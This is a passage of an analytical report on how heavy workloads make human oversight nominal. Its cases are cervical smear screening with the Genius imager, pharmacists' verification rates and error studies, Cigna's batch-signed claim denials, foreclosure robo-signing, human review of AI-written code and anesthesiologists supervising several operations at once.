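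The table shows how often the teams recognised high-grade changes or cancer, and how often they mistakenly reported them in smears with a milder or normal result. The last column gives the teams' sensitivity, *d′*, calculated here from the trial's totals.

| Method | Caught | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope alone | 74.0% | 2.8% | 2.56 |
| Older imager | 77.9% | 3.4% | 2.59 |
| Genius | 81.5% | 5.2% | 2.53 |

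With Genius, the teams missed 18.5% of the serious cases, compared with 26% by microscope. But *d′* hardly changed, which suggests that they were more willing to call a smear serious but no better at telling serious from mild. This calculation is rough because it pools twelve teams. A lower threshold for calling a smear serious may still be the right choice, because a missed high-grade change can do more harm than an extra examination. It would also be a gain if people did equally well in less time.

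A laboratory that switched from microscopes to Genius could lose seven percentage points of detection by working faster and still catch slightly more serious cases than it did with microscopes, as long as its teams resembled the average team in the trial.

Genius might not improve detection at every laboratory. At one, the share of serious cases caught rose from 54% with microscopes to 84% with Genius. At another, which had done best with microscopes, it fell from 87% to 78%. Cancer detection did not improve, with 64 of 96 readings correct by either method. The teams called cancer completely normal in four readings with Genius and one by microscope, too few to show which method is safer. Every team also used Genius last, so practice with the same slides could explain some of the improvement.

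Weatherhead and colleagues compared more than half a million cases from before and after the Dallas laboratory adopted Genius in August 2024. The average number of cases per cytotechnologist rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day, and the laboratory needed about eight cytotechnologists a day instead of ten. The rate of serious findings rose from about 51 to 57 in every 10,000 cases.

That is the opposite of what we would expect from overloaded screeners, and it is the strongest evidence that a higher ratio can be safe in this work. But the study had no biopsy results, so some of the extra findings may have been false alarms. One of its five authors works for Hologic. The largest increases came from four newer cytotechnologists, who might have sped up anyway as they gained experience. The fastest of them averaged about 122 cases a day, so the results don't cover workloads between that and 200.

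### Counting AI-assisted cases in 2025 and 2026

For Genius, the FDA kept the half-slide count and let more cases qualify for it. On the older imager, an abnormal cell in the selected fields requires a full review, which raises the count to 1.5. On Genius, the cytotechnologist can zoom in on any part of the digital slide, and the case counts as 0.5 even if she reports it as abnormal. It counts as 1.5 only if she also examines the glass slide. In one of the FDA's examples, a cytotechnologist reads 186 cases in a day, six of them also on glass, for a total of 99 slides. On the older imager, with full reviews for 15% of cases, she would have had to stop at about 153 cases.

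To support this, the FDA points to the 12 cytotechnologists in the trial. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds a case, and the faster ones were about as accurate as the slower ones. Almost all had median times below the 144 seconds that 200 cases a day would allow, so the limit may leave enough time for most cases. But they chose their own pace and fitted the trial around their other work, and about a third of the smears were abnormal, several times the share in Dallas. The trial therefore doesn't show how accurately they would screen the 190th smear of a day when nearly all were normal.

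The allowance may be generous for a different reason. In another comparison at the Dallas laboratory, *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (2025), reviews took 70.1 seconds with Genius and 138.0 with the older imager, and agreement with the final diagnosis was similar. At the Genius speed, 200 cases take just under four hours. A laboratory could use the other half of the day for breaks, difficult cases and second reviews, or ask the FDA for a smaller fraction than one half.

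New York's limit of 80 gynaecological slides a day is stricter than the federal one. A laboratory director may raise it to 96 for a person with documented accuracy, but must notify the state. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), published in August as proposed revisions, would raise the general limit to 100 and delete the exception. Someone screening for a full eight hours would have 4.8 minutes a slide instead of six. The proposal is stricter on one point, since only time spent examining slides would count toward the eight hours, not all time at work. Laboratories would still have to set individual limits and review them every six months, but would no longer have to show the state that a person is accurate enough to exceed 80.

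## Pharmacists checking rising numbers of prescriptions

In American hospitals, a pharmacist reviews almost every medication order before a nurse gives the drug. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* explains that a hospital has to pass a quality survey before the government will pay for the care of patients on federal health insurance, and that the surveyors expect this review except in a few cases, such as emergencies. In retail pharmacies, a pharmacist has to approve a prescription before the customer gets it.

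Unlike the Pap smear limit, the surveyors' expectation covers which orders a pharmacist reviews, not how many per hour. Many states limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise, and some allow remote verification, but neither kind of rule limits how many prescriptions a pharmacist may check.

### What a pharmacist checks, and for how long

Approving a prescription involves two checks. The first is whether the order suits the patient. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, the pharmacist considers the drug's dose, route, frequency and duration, and the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines. The second, called final verification, is whether the package holds the right drug at the right strength and carries the right patient's name.

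The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, timed the first check of 13,404 orders for ten common drugs in April 2022, as Ojha, Anderson and colleagues report in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*. The median check took 10 seconds. A quarter took 4 seconds or less, and a quarter took 34 seconds or more. About 2% of the orders were changed or did not pass review.

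These times are approximate because the researchers measured the gap between one approval and the next. A phone call in between would make a review look longer than it was, and a pharmacist who had already read the patient's chart for an earlier order would look faster than she was.

Ojha and colleagues also discuss an earlier study, in which researchers recorded pharmacists' screens as they verified 90 orders at an academic hospital. The researchers had sorted the orders by complexity, based on how much such orders vary, whether the drug was on a list of especially dangerous drugs, and a survey of pharmacists. Simple orders took 8.0 seconds on average, moderately complex ones 23.7 and the most complex 18.6. Times varied so much within each group of 30 that most of these differences could be due to chance. Pharmacists spent less time than the researchers had projected.

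Eight seconds can be enough to check an order, because hospital software already warns about allergies, interactions and duplicate orders, and the pharmacist may know the patient well. But four seconds is hardly enough to open a new patient's kidney results and work out a dose. To apply the time test for nominal oversight, we would need to know which orders pharmacists checked in four seconds.

### How many an hour

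Community pharmacists filled an average of 14.1 prescriptions an hour in early 2003, according to figures from 672 pharmacies in Pharmacy Times' *Understaffing Leads to Mistakes Burnout in the Pharmacy*. A non-chain pharmacist in California told Drug Topics that he processes 200 to 250 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift, or 25 to 31 an hour. A pharmacist's blog, The Honest Apothecary, gives a hypothetical example of 500 a day, or about 62 an hour.

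The claim that some pharmacists verify hundreds of prescriptions an hour is harder to support. At 10 seconds each, a hospital pharmacist could review 360 orders in an hour if she did nothing else. Hatfield (2012), in *The Impact of Computerized Provider Order Entry (CPOE) on Medication Order Processing*, observed pharmacists in four hospitals in one Houston-area system. Where doctors entered orders by computer, pharmacists spent about 48 minutes of each hour on "distributive" work, which includes processing orders and other tasks. If they spent all of that time on reviews, they could complete about 286 at 10 seconds each. But a few long reviews pull the average above the median, and if the average review took 20 seconds, the maximum would be about 143.

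A pharmacist might verify orders at a rate of hundreds an hour during a run of simple ones, but probably not for a whole shift. The claim is more plausible for central-fill sites, which package prescriptions for many pharmacies, if a pharmacist there does only the final check.

It is also hard to say how much the ratio has risen. Gianutsos (2025), a pharmacist and lawyer, reports in a training course for pharmacists that Americans filled 6.7 billion prescriptions in 2022, up from nearly 4 billion in 2009. The number of retail pharmacies fell by almost 4% between 2018 and 2023, and pharmacists took on far more vaccinations. Employers could have kept the ratio from rising by adding pharmacist hours as fast as the work grew, but complaints about staffing cuts suggest that many didn't. In a survey by California's pharmacy board, 91% of chain pharmacists said they lacked the staff for adequate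 patient care.

### Errors per shift and errors per order

A pharmacist who makes one error in every 10,000 orders will make 1.5 errors per 100 shifts if she verifies 150 orders a shift, and 4.5 if she verifies 450. Her errors per shift triple, but her accuracy and the risk to each patient stay the same. We need to measure errors per order to find out whether a heavier workload makes her less careful.

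*Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013), the best-known hospital study of pharmacists' workload, examined work at a large Houston hospital from July 2011 to June 2012. Fifty pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders, and the hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. Gorbach found that the error rate rose with the number of orders per pharmacist.

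Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015) reported research, published in a journal, that found pharmacists who verify more orders are more likely to make mistakes. It gave rates of 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders a shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400.

Those rates can't be for one pharmacist's shifts. At 200 orders a shift, a pharmacist verifies 20,000 orders in 100 shifts, and 2.58 errors in 20,000 orders is about 13 per 100,000. That is more than twice the hospital's overall rate, and the busier groups' rates would be even higher at any realistic workload.

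The figures do fit if a "shift" means the whole pharmacy's day, evening or night shift. The year had 1,098 of those, so 92 errors is 8.4 per 100 shifts. Gorbach also measured workload as an average across the pharmacists on a shift, which supports this reading.

If so, the number of orders in a shift depends on how many pharmacists were on duty as well as how hard each one worked. The last column of the table shows how many pharmacists would have to be on duty to produce the reported figures if the error rate stayed at 4.87 per 100,000 orders in all three groups. It assumes 150, 300 and 450 orders per pharmacist in the respective groups.

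| Orders per pharmacist per shift | Errors per 100 shifts | Pharmacists on duty, if accuracy never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 2.58 | 3.5 |
| 201 to 400 | 8.44 | 5.8 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 | 5.1 |

These are believable staffing levels for a hospital that is quieter at night and at weekends. The apparent effect of workload could therefore come entirely from shifts with more pharmacists handling more orders. If every shift had the same number of pharmacists, errors per order would have risen by about 64% between the first two groups and then fallen by about 12%. Even then, the study would not show pharmacists becoming less accurate above 400 orders.

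A hospital can use errors per shift to see when most of its errors happen. But to decide whether to hire another pharmacist, it needs the error rate per order, because splitting 450 orders between two pharmacists prevents errors only if they make fewer errors per order at the slower pace.

Kevin Garey, who supervised Gorbach's research, told Pharmacy Times that his main conclusion was "how remarkably safe" the process was overall. According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs*, the researchers called for further studies to find out how many orders a pharmacist can safely verify per hour.

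### Harmful drug pairs

Malone and colleagues (2007) combined a survey of the 672 community pharmacies mentioned above with insurance claims to see how often each one dispensed two drugs that could be dangerous together. Pharmacy Times reports that the risk of dispensing such a pair rose by 3% for each additional prescription a pharmacist filled per hour. If that rate compounds, the risk is about 34% higher at 24 prescriptions an hour than at 14.

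The 3% appears to be a rise in the rate of harmful pairs, not in their total number. AHRQ PSNet's *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (2010), a summary on a government patient safety site, describes the result as a higher risk of dispensing a potentially unsafe medication. The distinction matters here too because one more prescription an hour, on top of 14.1, is an increase of 7%. If the total number of harmful pairs rose by only 3% at a pharmacy with the same staff, the busier pharmacists would be more accurate per prescription.

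On that reading, Malone and colleagues provide better evidence than the Houston study that a faster pace makes checking worse. But they compared different pharmacies rather than the same pharmacists at two speeds. A busy pharmacy may have more elderly customers who take many drugs, so it could receive prescriptions for dangerous drug pairs more often. AHRQ PSNet notes that the study didn't establish whether any of these pairs harmed anyone. Some doctors may have prescribed them deliberately and monitored the patient.

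Gianutsos cites other research in which errors increased significantly once pharmacists filled more than 20 to 24 prescriptions an hour, so the Californian's 25 to 31 an hour deserves a close look. The safe limit will vary, since a pharmacy with good software and healthy customers could probably go faster than one without them.

### Errors that nobody reports

The Houston rate of 4.87 per 100,000 is almost certainly far too low. *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* (2021) cites studies that found 8.8 to 14.7 prescribing errors per 100 hospital orders. At 8.8 per 100, doctors at the Houston hospital would have made about 166,000 errors that year. If pharmacists had let only 92 through, they would have missed about one in 1,800, which is implausibly few for human checkers.

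The comparison is rough, because many prescribing errors are trivial and the pharmacists may have introduced some of the 92 mistakes themselves. But studies that look for errors directly find far more. *Identifying dispensing errors in pharmacies in a medical science school*, a study from Trinidad and Tobago, found errors in about 2.1% of prescriptions, more than 400 times the Houston rate. The researchers did not tell the pharmacists what the study was about. Their broad definition of an error, which included missing doses and wrong patient names as well as wrong drugs, must explain part of the gap. A review of 62 studies that Gianutsos cites put dispensing errors at 1.6%.

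Errors go unreported for several reasons. Pharmacists told reporters that staff routinely hide small mistakes, especially if they have made one before. Most state boards don't require pharmacies to report errors. Errors may also go unnoticed for weeks. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory points out that outpatient prescriptions usually last 30 days and sometimes 90, so a patient may take the wrong pills for a month or longer. Of the 1,044 outpatient pharmacy errors it analysed, 56% had reached the patient. *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey in Nebraska, found that a third of pharmacists reported being involved in an error in the previous six months.

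Even when staff underreport errors, quiet and busy shifts can be compared as long as staff report the same share of errors on both. But busy staff have less time to fill in forms, so they may report a smaller share. Suppose a pharmacy makes 20 errors in a quiet week and reports half of them, then makes 40 in a busy week and reports a quarter. Its log will show 10 errors for each week, although the number of errors doubled.

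The *Chicago Tribune* tested pharmacies in a way that didn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake. Its reporters presented pairs of prescriptions that were dangerous together, and 52% of the pharmacies they tested failed to warn them. This is close to the planted-fault test for nominal oversight. The result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to workload, but repeating the test at busy and quiet times would.

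### Caps, quotas and staffing rules

After the *Tribune*'s investigation, Chicago's city council took up a proposal to cap each pharmacist's workload directly, at 10 prescriptions an hour. A pharmacy working at the 2003 average of 14.1 would have needed about 41% more pharmacist hours to comply. Decades earlier, a pharmacists' association had asked for a limit of 15 an hour, which a pharmacy at that average could have met without hiring anyone.

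An hourly cap treats every prescription alike, although the screen recordings suggest that some take about three times as long as others. It could also make patients wait for urgent drugs. A weighted count would be fairer, but someone would have to choose the weights, as with the half-slide rule for Pap smears.

Several states have regulated quotas or staffing instead. California bans chain pharmacies from setting quotas, which it defines as fixed numbers or formulas for measuring how often a pharmacist or technician performs licensed tasks. Virginia passed temporary rules against production quotas in late 2024. West Virginia, New York and Illinois considered laws like California's but did not pass them.

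A quota ban removes one source of pressure on pharmacists but doesn't limit their work. A chain can drop its target of 25 prescriptions an hour and also cut a second pharmacist's shift, leaving the remaining pharmacist to serve the same queue of customers alone. She can't send them away, and the chain still has an incentive to spread her wages over more prescriptions.

California's Stop Dangerous Pharmacies Act, in force since 2024, deals with part of this problem. It lets the pharmacist in charge set staffing, and the pharmacist on duty can close the pharmacy if she thinks it has too few staff to work safely. During business hours, a chain pharmacy must also have at least one clerk or technician who does only pharmacy work. Pharmacies that average fewer than 75 prescriptions a day are exempt unless the pharmacist also provides services such as vaccinations.

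The pharmacist's power to close the shop is strong on paper, but like the slaughter inspector who can slow the line, she has to use it while people are waiting and her employer is losing money. Gianutsos reports that many pharmacists fear retaliation for speaking up about unsafe conditions, because employers can easily replace them. One chain pharmacist said her employer had reprimanded her for taking too long to verify prescriptions, although her extra care had caught several serious mistakes.

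In 2024, Ohio adopted rules that let pharmacists formally ask for more staff. The owner must answer in writing within 14 business days, and the pharmacy must keep the answer for three years so that inspectors can see it. This creates evidence that the owner knew about a problem. The rules also require pharmacies to fill most new prescriptions within three business days, because patients had complained of delays. If an owner refuses to hire, that deadline gives an overloaded pharmacist another reason to hurry. Ohio also bans quotas, but only for "ancillary services".

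Enforcement has lagged behind the rules. California's board told reporters that retail pharmacies routinely break them and then fail to provide the records inspectors need to check complaints. In April 2025, Gianutsos called enforcement of the new state rules generally "spotty".

When boards do act, they tend to investigate the pharmacist rather than her working conditions. In Nevada, two pharmacists gave a pregnant woman misoprostol, a drug that can end a pregnancy, instead of the fertility treatment her doctor had prescribed. The state board fined both pharmacists, suspended their licences, and fined the chain that employed them $10,000. The chain's lawyer objected that the only allegation against the company was "that they had these pharmacists". The board didn't accept this defence, but it fits Elish's account of the human operator who absorbs the blame.

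### Scanners, software and the remaining work

Pharmacy chains opposed Ohio's rules. One told the board to regulate "the practice of pharmacy rather than the business of pharmacy". Chain representatives denied that conditions were unsafe and defended their targets for speed, telephone hold times and vaccinations as standard in the industry. They said the targets were meant to assess quality, not to punish staff. But a speed target doesn't measure whether staff fill prescriptions correctly.

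Technology gives the chains a better argument. A barcode scanner can compare the package with the order and catch a wrong drug more reliably than a tired person reading labels. Wrong drugs and wrong doses were the most common types of error in Houston. The product involved most often was a pneumonia vaccine that someone had ordered twice, and software can also check for duplicate orders.

Scanning helps mainly with the pharmacist's second check, the final verification. If a doctor orders too high a dose for a patient with failing kidneys, the package will still match the order, so the scan won't catch the error. A scanner might therefore justify a much higher ratio for final verification but not for reviewing orders. The final check may not need a pharmacist. Gianutsos describes programmes in which a trained technician does it after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. In hospitals and similar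 institutions, technicians were at least as accurate as pharmacists, and the arrangement gave pharmacists one to five more hours a day for patients.

Computerized ordering spares pharmacists from deciphering handwriting and typing in orders, but they may not spend the time saved on more difficult work. Hatfield found that pharmacists at hospitals with computerized ordering spent less time on clinical work (3.8 minutes of each hour, compared with 5.1 at hospitals without it) and more time processing and distributing drugs.

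The Mayo Clinic tested software that could take over part of the order review. Ojha and colleagues gave it rules for the ten drugs and ran it in the background, without showing pharmacists the results. It would have passed 56% of the orders, including 105 of the 271 that pharmacists had not approved as written. Most of those 105 involved scheduling changes or duplicates, and the researchers found no significant safety concerns. They called for more research before any hospital relied on such a system.

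Unlike the camera at the cylinder plant, this software would remove mostly sound items. Problems would make up 2.8% of the orders left for pharmacists, up from 2.0%, so pharmacists should be slightly less likely to miss one through the rare-target effect. If the number of pharmacists stayed the same, they could give each remaining order about 2.3 times as much attention. If the hospital instead cut pharmacist hours by 56%, each pharmacist would review as many orders an hour as before, but far fewer of them would be easy.

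## Reviewers who sign in bulk: insurance denials, foreclosure affidavits and AI-written code

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That appears to be too little time to open a patient's file.

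### How Cigna denied claims in batches

Many states require an insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect these doctors, called medical directors, to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use their expertise. California allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

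Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", lists the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. Software compares the codes on a claim with this list. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes into a batch, and a medical director signs the denials electronically. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

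In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. Even without that figure, the doctors' totals limit how long each review could have taken. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had an average of 9.5 seconds per claim. On the same schedule, two colleagues who denied about 80,000 and 63,000 claims would have had about 14 and 18 seconds.

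Nobody can read a medical history and weigh it against a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds. If "review" means what the regulators described, PxDx fails the time test even on the most generous assumptions. The 300,000 denials took doctors about 100 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors.

### Why faster review meant more denials

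Before PxDx, a nurse typically screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about the same, so Cigna often paid for them. The duty to have a doctor review denials protected patients with small claims, because it made refusing those claims unprofitable. That protection disappeared once a doctor could sign thousands of denials in an hour.

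Cigna's handling of one nerve test shows how much the savings from denials depended on the cost of review. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for the test without looking at the file. It added the test to the PxDx list after its staff estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had needed a $200 review, the reviews would have cost over $1 million a year more than the denials saved.

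Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. It had much less information about mistakes, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If one denial in ten was wrong, and 5% of wrongly refused patients appealed, 28,500 of 30,000 wrong denials would never have been appealed.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so a denial affects who pays and doesn't stop anyone from getting care. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) argued that PxDx only checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

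Cigna gave its most detailed account in the *Joint Scheduling Report*, where it said that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. The policies rested on published medical evidence, so in Cigna's view doctors could rely on them without repeating the research.

Part of this defence is reasonable. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, the review may involve nothing more than comparing two codes, and software will do that more reliably than a tired doctor. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer could present the refusal as an automatic coverage decision. ProPublica reported that Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims but don't use that system to reject claims on medical grounds.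 Cigna, by contrast, told patients in denials signed by a doctor that a test was "not medically necessary".

One of those patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose physician had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor's decision suggests that a slower review would not have fixed everything, because a reviewer who opens the file but applies the same rule mechanically will make the same mistake.

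### The lawsuit in 2026

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California removed three of the six named patients from the claims about PxDx because Cigna had produced evidence that it didn't use the system on them, and they had no evidence to the contrary (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

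Judge Dale Drozd let the other three argue that Cigna had broken its duty to act in their interests. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this as allowing software to decide, in the judge's words, "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courthouse News reports that he found this reading contradicted the plan's plain language. He ruled only that the patients had a case to argue and did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done.

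He also dismissed the patients' direct claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. So proving that no doctor really reviewed their claims would not by itself establish that Cigna should have paid.

The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that the two sides agreed in August 2026 to drop another patient from the case. Two patients remain, and only one of them still has a claim under California law. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the stipulation. Under its proposed schedule, the patients will ask on 29 October 2026 to represent everyone in their position, and written arguments on that request will run until March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. After three years, it has not yet decided how much attention a medical director must give a claim. A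 similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Foreclosure affidavits

American courts had already dealt with bulk signing after the housing crash of 2008. In roughly half the states, a lender usually has to sue to take a borrower's home. Few borrowers contest the case, so lenders often win without a trial by filing an *affidavit*, a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. The employee who signs it swears to personal knowledge of the facts, normally from checking the loan records, and a notary witnesses the signature.

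In depositions in 2009 and 2010, employees described a different practice, which the press called *robo-signing*. A GMAC Mortgage employee said he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking their contents, and usually without a notary present. At JPMorgan Chase, a team of eight signed about 18,000 a month. An executive at OneWest Bank signed about 750 a week and spent no more than 30 seconds on each.

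If the signers had done nothing else all working day, they would have had about one minute per document at GMAC, 4.5 minutes at Chase and just over three at OneWest. The OneWest executive used less than a sixth of that time, so volume alone doesn't explain her speed. Her employer presumably wanted her for other work, and nobody checked whether she had read the files.

The foreclosure affidavits were easier to challenge than Cigna's denials because each signer had sworn to a statement about their own knowledge, and a borrower's lawyer could ask them under oath whether it was true. A Cigna denial letter gives a conclusion about the patient's treatment, and patients have needed years of document requests and depositions to find out how the doctor reached it.

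In the Maine case that exposed GMAC's practice, *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury*, the trial judge set aside the ruling in the lender's favor and ordered the lender to pay the borrower's legal costs. The state's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" in 2011, but upheld the trial judge's decision not to hold the lender in contempt. In most cases, a lender with a bad affidavit could file again with a proper one.

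Federal banking regulators examined 14 mortgage companies and reported in April 2011 that employees had sworn to facts they hadn't checked. They also found that the borrowers in their sample of about 2,800 files were seriously behind on their payments, and that the companies generally had the documents they needed to foreclose. If those findings are right, honest affidavits would have stopped few of the sampled foreclosures. But the sample was a tiny share of the foreclosures in those years, and a borrower who is behind can still owe much less than the affidavit claims.

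In the National Mortgage Settlement of February 2012, the five largest mortgage companies agreed with the federal government and 49 states to provide about $25 billion, mostly as relief for borrowers. The settlement also required affidavit signers to review reliable evidence of the debt and the right to foreclose, and required the companies to check samples of completed affidavits regularly. The companies could no longer pay staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste, but the settlement did not limit how many affidavits one person could sign.

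### What counts as a real review

California responded to automated denials with Senate Bill 1120, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025. It bars health plans from letting an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" deny care as medically unnecessary. A physician or other competent professional must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Because the law covers "other software tool[s]," Cigna's dispute over the term "algorithm" is largely irrelevant for future cases.

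European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect people, which gives companies a reason to add a human at the end. Under guidelines that the European Union's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

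| Rule | What the reviewer must do | What follows if the review is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure affidavit | Know the facts, usually from the loan records, and swear to them | A court can reject the affidavit and award costs, but the lender can usually try again |
| California's 2024 law | Consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | The state regulator can penalise the health plan |
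| European data protection law | Have the power to change the decision, and consider the relevant data | The decision counts as automated, and stricter rules apply |

Under the European remedy, a company gains nothing legally from a token signature, because the law treats the decision as if nobody had signed it. In the foreclosure cases, the usual remedy was a properly signed affidavit. This did little for borrowers who owed the money, and it gave lenders only a weak reason to slow down unless courts also imposed costs.

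None of these rules sets a minimum time or a maximum number of cases. California's rule comes closest to making the time test practical, because it names things a reviewer must consider. A regulator can measure how long it takes to open and read a patient's history, then check the insurer's computer logs to see whether anyone opened it. But the law requires reviewers to consider the history only "as applicable", so an insurer could argue that a routine blood test needs no history.

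The California law also leaves out many patients. The federal benefits law of 1974 that Hacker used as an example of drift still exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance regulation. An insurer that administers such a plan can review the plan's claims under different rules from those for insurance it sells.

### Code review without a legal duty

Software companies usually have a second developer review new code before it goes into the product, though no law requires this for most software. A developer submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes, and a colleague can comment on it, approve it or ask for revisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026.

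In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests (sets of changes accepted into the code) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the number had risen 2.3-fold. Output changed little when the target was announced, but it rose when each developer started using the tools and kept rising with use. AI produced about 90% of pull requests by the end of the period.

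The company had about 1.5 times as many people reviewing code as in early 2025, but 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
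| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. These figures don't prove that reviewers stopped reading, because a reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. Automation bias could also play a part if reviewers approve changes because an AI tool has already passed them.

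Unlike the insurer's doctors and the mortgage signers, these reviewers could legally leave work unreviewed, so the company's records show the loss of human review. If a law had required a human to approve every change, the remaining 32% would probably have had an approval too, and the records would have shown 100% coverage.

The study also found evidence that some human reviewers were still doing real work. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision. The slowest tenth of merged requests with a written human review took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Rather than speeding up human review, the company kept up by letting more changes bypass it.

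### Why steady revert rates don't settle the matter

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because it broke something. If weaker review were letting many more defects through, reverts should become more common. He and colleagues found that reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

A steady revert rate doesn't show that reviewers catch as large a share of defects as before. Suppose 5% of changes used to contain a serious defect and reviewers caught 40% of them, so 3% of changes went through with a defect. If AI tools now write better code and only 3.75% of changes are defective, but reviewers catch only 20% of those, 3% still go through with a defect. The revert rate would stay the same even though the reviewers' miss rate had risen from 60% to 80%. Automated reviewers could hide a similar decline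 by catching what the humans now miss.

Even if the defect rate stays the same, 3.1 times as many changes bring 3.1 times as many defects. At the company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, but pull requests rose faster, by a factor of 1.8 on the same measure.

Many defects never lead to a revert. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and nobody has a reason to revert code that works but is hard to maintain. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new, or link a fix to the lines it repaired. Fixes were disproportionately common in the week or two after a developer merged AI-written code, but new features were too, to the same degree.

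The merge rate is even less informative, because a high rate could result from excellent work or from no real checking, just as a low number of rejected cylinders could.

The company could learn more by planting known bugs in a sample of pull requests, with safeguards to keep them out of the product. If human reviewers found few bugs that the AI had missed, even at the old workload, the company would lose little by dropping routine human review. If they found many only when they had fewer pull requests to read, the company would need more reviewers or less code.

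## Anesthesiologists directing several operations at once

An overseer can check carcasses, smears, prescriptions and insurance claims one after another, but operations run at the same time. In many American hospitals, one anesthesiologist is responsible for two, three or four unconscious patients in different rooms. Under this concurrent supervision, she may have enough time over the day and still be in another room when a patient needs her.

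Each patient also has someone in the room throughout, according to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*. This is usually a nurse anesthetist (a nurse with specialist training), but it can be an anesthesia assistant or a doctor in training. The anesthesiologist directs their work and moves between rooms. Anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists have long disputed whether nurse anesthetists need a doctor's supervision.

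### What Medicare pays for

Medicare calls this arrangement *medical direction*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, it pays the anesthesiologist for directing a case only if she does seven things for that patient:

- examines the patient beforehand
- prescribes the anesthesia plan
- takes part personally in its most demanding parts, including induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (waking the patient up) where these apply
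- makes sure that a qualified person does whatever she doesn't do herself
- monitors the anesthetic at frequent intervals
- stays physically present and available for emergencies
- provides any care the patient needs afterwards

An anesthesiologist may direct at most four cases at once, and she can't take on other work that would stop her from doing any of the seven tasks required of her.

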